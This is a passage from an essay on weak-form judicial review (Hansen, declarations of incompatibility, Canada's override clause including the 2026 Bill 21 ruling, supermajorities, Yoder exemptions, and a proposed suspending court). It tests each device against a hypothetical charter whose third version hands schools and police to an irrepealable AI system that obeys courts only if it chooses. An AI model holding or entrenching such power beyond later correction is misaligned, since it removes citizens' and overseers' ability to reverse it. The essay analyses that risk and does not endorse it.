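|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Yes, if officials obey | Yes, if officials obey | Yes, with some disruption |
| Version 2 | Yes, if officials obey | Yes, but less easily as staff leave | Valid in law, but very hard to carry out |
| Version 3 | Yes, if officials obey | Only while people control the police | No, unless the system obeys courts |

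Under version 1, the main danger to the ruling is the majority, which could pass a slightly different law or appoint new judges. Dahl's figures suggest that a lasting majority would probably succeed. The community would still benefit modestly, gaining time to look for allies and perhaps winning better terms.

Under version 2, even willing officials may be unable to obey a ruling once the caseworkers and teachers have gone. Judges who expected benefits to go unpaid for months would probably hesitate to order an immediate shutdown, and a government that disliked the ruling could use the disruption as an excuse to do nothing. As with Southern schools, compliance would depend on money. Here the money would be needed to hire and train people again, and only the legislature could provide it.

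Under version 3, a ruling before deployment would still depend on people. Ministers would have to accept it, and if they did not, engineers could refuse to switch on the system and police officers could refuse to hand over their work. A court might get this cooperation if the public understood that the law could never be repealed, since some supporters of the charter would not want a permanent law. If the court had been captured or refused to hear the case, engineers and officers could still refuse, but they would have no ruling to cite.

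Whether a ruling would hold would also depend on the order in which the system took over institutions. Human officers could enforce a ruling for most of the transition if the system took over the schools first and the police last. If it started with the police, it might be too late for an effective ruling before any school had changed its lessons.

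## Review that delays a decision or sends it back

A government has less reason to defy a court that can only delay a law or ask the legislature to reconsider it. Waldron does not aim his argument at such weak review, because the legislature still makes the final decision and citizens therefore keep an equal say in the result. Whether weak review would protect anyone from a permanent decision depends largely on what happens while the legislature reconsiders.

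### Interpretation and declarations

The leading case on New Zealand's interpretive duty, under which judges prefer a reading that fits the Bill of Rights Act, is *R v Hansen* (2007). Most of the judges followed roughly these steps:

1. Work out what Parliament meant.
2. Ask whether that meaning limits a protected right.
3. If it does, ask whether a free and democratic society could justify the limit.
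4. If not, look for another meaning that the words can bear.
5. Adopt that meaning if there is one. Otherwise, apply the law as Parliament meant it.

Paul Hansen was charged under a law that presumed anyone with a certain amount of cannabis was a supplier unless they proved otherwise. He wanted the judges to read "proved" as requiring him only to raise a doubt. They thought the words could not mean that, so the presumption stood.

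British judges went further in *Ghaidan v Godin-Mendoza* (2004), reading a law about people living together "as husband and wife" to include a same-sex couple. They make a declaration of incompatibility only where no such reading is possible. The Ministry of Justice's *Responding to human rights judgments* (2025) counts 63 declarations between October 2000 and July 2025. Higher courts overturned 13, and five concerned provisions that Parliament had already amended. Ministers or Parliament changed the law in response to 27 and dealt with one by other means, while 17 were still unresolved.

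That is a good record, but a British claimant who wins a declaration but no new law can go to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the United Kingdom, so the figures may partly reflect that court's influence. Unpopular claimants have also waited a long time. A Scottish court declared the ban on prisoners' voting incompatible with rights in 2007, and the government responded only in 2018, by letting a small number of prisoners on temporary release vote.

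New Zealand has no such court to back up its judges' declarations, and they have made only a handful. The first also concerned prisoners. The Spinoff reports that Parliament banned all prisoners from voting in 2010 and that Arthur Taylor, a longtime prisoner, won a declaration against the ban in 2015. The Supreme Court upheld the declaration in 2018, and in 2020 a Labour-led government gave the vote back to people serving less than three years. In December 2025 a new majority removed the vote again for people who commit offences after the change, according to the New Zealand Department of Corrections' *Voting in prison*. RNZ's *Electoral Amendment Bill passes its third reading in Parliament* (2025) notes that Parliament passed the new law despite a finding that it was inconsistent with the Bill of Rights Act.

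Since 2022 the attorney-general has had to notify Parliament of every declaration, and the government has had to respond. A committee of members studies each declaration before the House debates it. This process first applied that November, when the Supreme Court of New Zealand (2022) declared that a voting age of 18 discriminates against people aged 16 and 17. The government promised a bill to lower the age. It later dropped the change for general elections, which would have needed the votes of 75% of members, and proposed it only for local elections. The next government abandoned that bill.

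Nathan (2024), in *In Dissent of Dialogue*, doubts that this process should be called "dialogue", as scholars often call it. The Supreme Court regards a declaration as a statement of the claimants' rights, whereas Parliament treats it as the start of a conversation. She also complains that some committee members disputed the ruling instead of considering how to respond, and that one misread a dissent. Her criticism of the misreading is fair, but a legislature with the last word must be free to conclude that the judges were wrong, and Waldron would want its members to argue about whether they were.

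### Canada's five-year override

Canadian courts can strike down laws that violate the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, but section 33 lets Parliament or a provincial legislature state in a law that it applies despite certain Charter rights, including freedom of religion, free speech and equality. The override expires after five years. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Notwithstanding Clause* explains that a legislature may renew it any number of times, but cannot use it against democratic, mobility or minority-language rights. No Canadian legislature may sit for more than five years, so voters get an election before any renewal.

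Quebec was the first to use the notwithstanding clause. In 1982 it re-enacted all its existing laws with an override attached, to protest the new constitution. It let that override lapse, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Section 33*. Legislatures then used the clause rarely until 2018. If each statute counts once, they have used it 26 times since 1982, 12 of them after 2017. Other methods give higher figures. Koshan (2026), in *The Notwithstanding Clause x 4 in Alberta*, counts four uses in one month of 2025 in two statutes, one of which ended a teachers' strike.

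Quebec's Bill 21 of 2019 is the use of the override that matters most to the religious community. It bars teachers, police officers and some other public workers from wearing religious symbols at work. Quebec attached the override before any court had ruled, and has renewed it once.

On 27 November 2026, in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), six of seven judges at the Supreme Court of Canada held that Quebec had validly used the override for its secularism law. Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that a legislature needs neither an earlier ruling against it nor any substantive justification to use the override (CBA National, *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law*, 2026). Three judges would still have struck down the law under a separate guarantee of equality between the sexes. The majority answered that this guarantee only guides the interpretation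 of other rights. In *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, Macfarlane (2026) considers that reading contrary to the clause's text and history. All seven judges agreed that Quebec could not forbid members of its legislature to cover their faces, because the override does not apply to democratic rights.

Four judges also said that a court may declare a law inconsistent with the Charter even while an override protects it. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis thought such declarations could help voters by "informing citizens how their representatives have chosen to temporarily override rights", according to Mach (2026), in *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*. But a different majority made no declaration about Bill 21. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that the four judges' view is binding, because only one of them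 had to rely on it. Nine judges will consider the question in March 2027, in a case about Saskatchewan's rules on pupils' pronouns.

Waldron counted Canada as a strong-review country in 2006 because its legislatures rarely used the override, but that description is now out of date. He also complained that the override misrepresents what legislators believe. A legislature that disagrees with judges about what religious freedom requires has to announce that its law applies notwithstanding religious freedom, as if it did not care about the right.

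### The case for a second look

In *The New Commonwealth Model of Constitutionalism* (2013), the legal scholar Stephen Gardbaum defends these systems as a distinct alternative to both legislative and judicial supremacy. Ministers or officials check a bill against rights before it passes, courts review the law afterwards, and the legislature can then keep the law by an ordinary vote. Judges may notice a violation that legislators missed, but a mistaken ruling need not stop a good law. Gardbaum compares the model to a mixed economy, which tries to combine the strengths of markets and planning. The model works as he intends only if legislators take rulings seriously and are still willing to reject some.

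Mark Tushnet, another legal scholar, stresses that under weak review a legislature can respond to a ruling as soon as its next session, whereas Americans who think the Supreme Court has misread a right must amend the constitution or wait for new justices. In *Weak Courts, Strong Rights* (2008), he adds that weak review may suit rights to housing or welfare. Judges can find that a government has done too little without taking over its budget, and the court and government can then work towards a better policy. This could help the woman in West Virginia whose care funding was cut by an algorithm, because a court could tell the agency to produce a fairer method without designing one itself.

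Tushnet also doubts that weak review is stable. If legislators always comply with court rulings, it becomes strong review in practice, and if they never do, it protects nobody. Britain has moved some way towards the first outcome. New Zealand came close to the second with its prisoners, who lost the vote again within six years of regaining it. Recent Canadian overrides have restricted the rights of religious minorities, transgender young people and strikers, and the first two groups are too small to threaten many politicians' seats. Weak review seems to work best when a legislature has overlooked a group or treated it carelessly. It offers much less protection when the majority acts deliberately.

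### Delaying powers and supermajorities

A second chamber can also make a majority wait. Under the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949, Britain's unelected House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year, after which the elected House of Commons can pass them alone. Seven acts became law this way between 1914 and 2004, including a ban on hunting foxes with dogs. But the Lords keep a full veto over any bill to extend a parliament beyond five years, so the Commons cannot postpone an election past that limit on its own.

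In Sweden, ten of the 349 members of parliament can force a twelve-month delay on a bill that restricts certain rights, unless five-sixths of those voting support passing it at once. A party with 8% of the seats would have about 28 members, so the religious community could use this rule if it had its own party.

A supermajority rule stops a bill altogether unless enough members support it. The political scientist Anthony McGann argues in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority* (2004) that such a rule protects only minorities who like things as they are, although people often assume that it protects minorities in general. A minority harmed by an existing law must win over more members to undo it if change requires two-thirds than if it requires a simple majority.

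In *Counting the Many* (2014), a history of supermajority rules, Melissa Schwartzberg argues that such a rule gives a veto to any minority that is large enough, which vulnerable groups usually aren't. Southern senators used a two-thirds rule for ending debate to obstruct civil rights bills for decades. In New Zealand, the 75% requirement helped keep 16-year-olds from voting. Schwartzberg prefers procedures that make a majority slow down and deliberate but still let it decide.

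Under a two-thirds rule, the 60% who support the example statute could not pass it. The community makes up only 8%, far short of the third needed to block the statute, so it would depend on other opponents. If support rose to 70%, the rule would no longer protect the community.

McGann's argument assumes that the losing side can later change the decision, so it is strong against a supermajority rule for version 1 and much weaker against one for version 3. A country that did adopt such a rule should require a two-thirds vote to make a decision permanent but only a bare majority to reverse it, because requiring two-thirds for reversal too would protect a permanent law from its later opponents.

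### Exempting the people most affected

A court can excuse a group from a law instead of stopping it. Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16. Three Amish fathers took their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after the eighth grade, believing that high school would draw them away from their faith and community. A court fined each father five dollars. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the state had violated their religious freedom. It relied on evidence that the Amish had lived this way for three centuries and trained their children for farm work. The justices thought one or two more years of school would add little for the children but might destroy the community's way of life.

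The ruling left the law in force for everyone else, so a majority lost very little. But Chief Justice Warren Burger warned that a philosophical objection to modern society, like that of the writer Henry David Thoreau, would not have been enough. Most of the 40% who oppose the example statute would therefore get no exemption. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, objected that the Court had considered the parents' wishes but, with one exception, not the children's. An exemption for the community's schools would raise the same problem.

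In 1990 the US Supreme Court held that religious believers generally have no constitutional right to be excused from a neutral law that applies to everyone, so the community would find it hard to win exemptions from the charter's benefit rules or policing. But in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) the Court relied on *Yoder* to let parents withdraw their children from public school lessons that used storybooks with gay and transgender characters. The community might win a similar right to withdraw its children from particular lessons.

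### Running the devices on the example statute

The table assumes that each device is already in place when the legislature votes.

| Device | Version 1, easy to repeal | Version 2, costly to repeal | Version 3, impossible to repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive duty | Softens vague parts of the charter | The same, but cannot bring back lost staff | Defeats an ambiguous ban on repeal, but not an explicit one |
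| Declaration of incompatibility | Gives opponents an argument at the next election | Helps if it comes before staff leave | Has no effect once the system controls the police |
| Five-year override | Forces a new vote | Forces a vote when repeal is already costly | Expires too late |
| One-year delay | Allows more time to campaign | Allows time to plan for a reversal | Gives one more year to notice the ban |
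| Two-thirds rule | Blocks the law at 60% support | Blocks it at 60% | Blocks it at 60%, but not at 70% |
| Religious exemption | Protects the community's schools | Also keeps some human teachers in work | Lasts only while the system respects it |

The override fails version 3 because its protection depends on its expiring. Suppose the legislature attaches an override to the charter and the system takes over the police within a year. Four years later the override lapses and a court can strike down the charter for violating religious freedom, but nobody can enforce the ruling. A sunset clause, under which the whole law would expire unless legislators renewed it, would fail for the same reason.

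A Canadian court would have a better argument against version 3, because the override does not apply to democratic rights. In the Bill 21 case, the judges interpreted the right to vote as including a meaningful role in the electoral process. A challenger could argue that a vote that cannot affect schools, benefits or policing is not very meaningful. No Canadian court has decided such a case, and cases about the right have mostly concerned who may vote and stand for office.

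Under version 2, an exempt community that kept its own schools and welfare offices would have an unexpected benefit for the country, because its teachers and caseworkers would still know how to work without the system. They would be too few to replace it quickly, but they could train others. Under version 3, the AI system would decide who belonged to the exempt community and what counted as one of its schools. If the community grew, split or changed its beliefs, no legislature could adjust the terms.

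### A court that can only suspend

All these devices leave a gap where a law is about to become irreversible. A narrower court could fill it. Instead of striking down laws, it could only suspend a measure until a legislature elected after the next general election confirmed it. The procedure might work like this:

1. Anyone subject to the law may ask for a ruling before it takes effect, and the court must answer within a few months.
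2. The court asks only whether a later legislature could repeal the measure and have officials carry out the repeal. It does not ask whether the measure is wise or just.
3. If the answer is no, it suspends the parts that cause the problem and lets the rest of the law take effect.
4. After the election, the new legislature may confirm those parts by an ordinary majority, and the court cannot suspend them again.

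Sweden has long used a similar delay for constitutional amendments, which parliament must approve twice with an election in between. The proposed court would extend the delay to ordinary laws with permanent effects, so a majority could not avoid the second vote by putting a permanent change in a security bill.

Under version 1, the court would have nothing to suspend. Under version 3, it would suspend the ban on repeal, and the charter could take effect as version 1. Version 2 is harder, because the court would have to judge how much disruption makes repeal unrealistic. It might reasonably suspend only the dismissal of the last teachers, caseworkers and police officers. The court would also suspend a one-off decision such as publishing the school software, which nobody could recall. It should not suspend a law if the opportunity the law uses would be gone by the next election, as with the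 international agreement that a country can join only this year.

Dworkin's followers could object that a second vote does not remedy a violation of rights. If version 3 denies citizens their part in governing themselves, it does so just as much after two majorities have approved it, and anyone born later has taken part in neither vote. The delay would add only a few new voters, since those who come of age during a four-year term make up roughly 6% of an electorate aged 18 to about 80. They would also dislike a court that had to ignore religious freedom, because it could delay a harmless permanent measure but do nothing about a cruel one that was easy to repeal.

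Suspension also prevents fewer wrongs than a veto. If a violation would last 100 years and the harm from a mistaken veto would last five, a veto makes sense once the chance of a violation passes about 5%. If the court can only suspend the law, and the next legislature has a one-in-four chance of rejecting a harmful one, that threshold rises to about 17%. The court would therefore need better evidence before suspending a law than before vetoing it, although a mistaken suspension would be easier to correct.

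Waldron's followers would object that the judges still decide by majority vote whether a measure is irreversible, a question on which citizens disagree. A suspension could also make a government in its first year wait three or four years for its law, and the government would never get it if it lost the election for unrelated reasons. Voters choose a legislature on many issues at once, so the new members could not claim a clear mandate on this one. Latham's worry that legislators will leave matters of principle to the judges applies here too. Waldron's followers could also ask why the power to suspend should not go instead to an elected second chamber or, as in Sweden, to a fixed number of legislators.

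These objections are strongest under version 2, where the case depends on a forecast, and weaker where the law itself forbids repeal. Suspending such a law takes no decision away from citizens permanently, and it gives voters at the next election a say that the law would have denied them. Waldron's followers would find it hard to call this an insult to political equality.

But for version 3, Dworkin's followers have the stronger argument. Once the second legislature had confirmed the ban on repeal, the country would be where it would have been without the court, only a few years later. A rule that no legislature may ban repeal would prevent this, and voters would lose only the power to bind their successors. Suspension is better suited to a decision to publish the software, because publishing leaves later voters free to govern. In that case, a second vote would be a reasonable precaution,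 and a permanent veto would give judges too much power.
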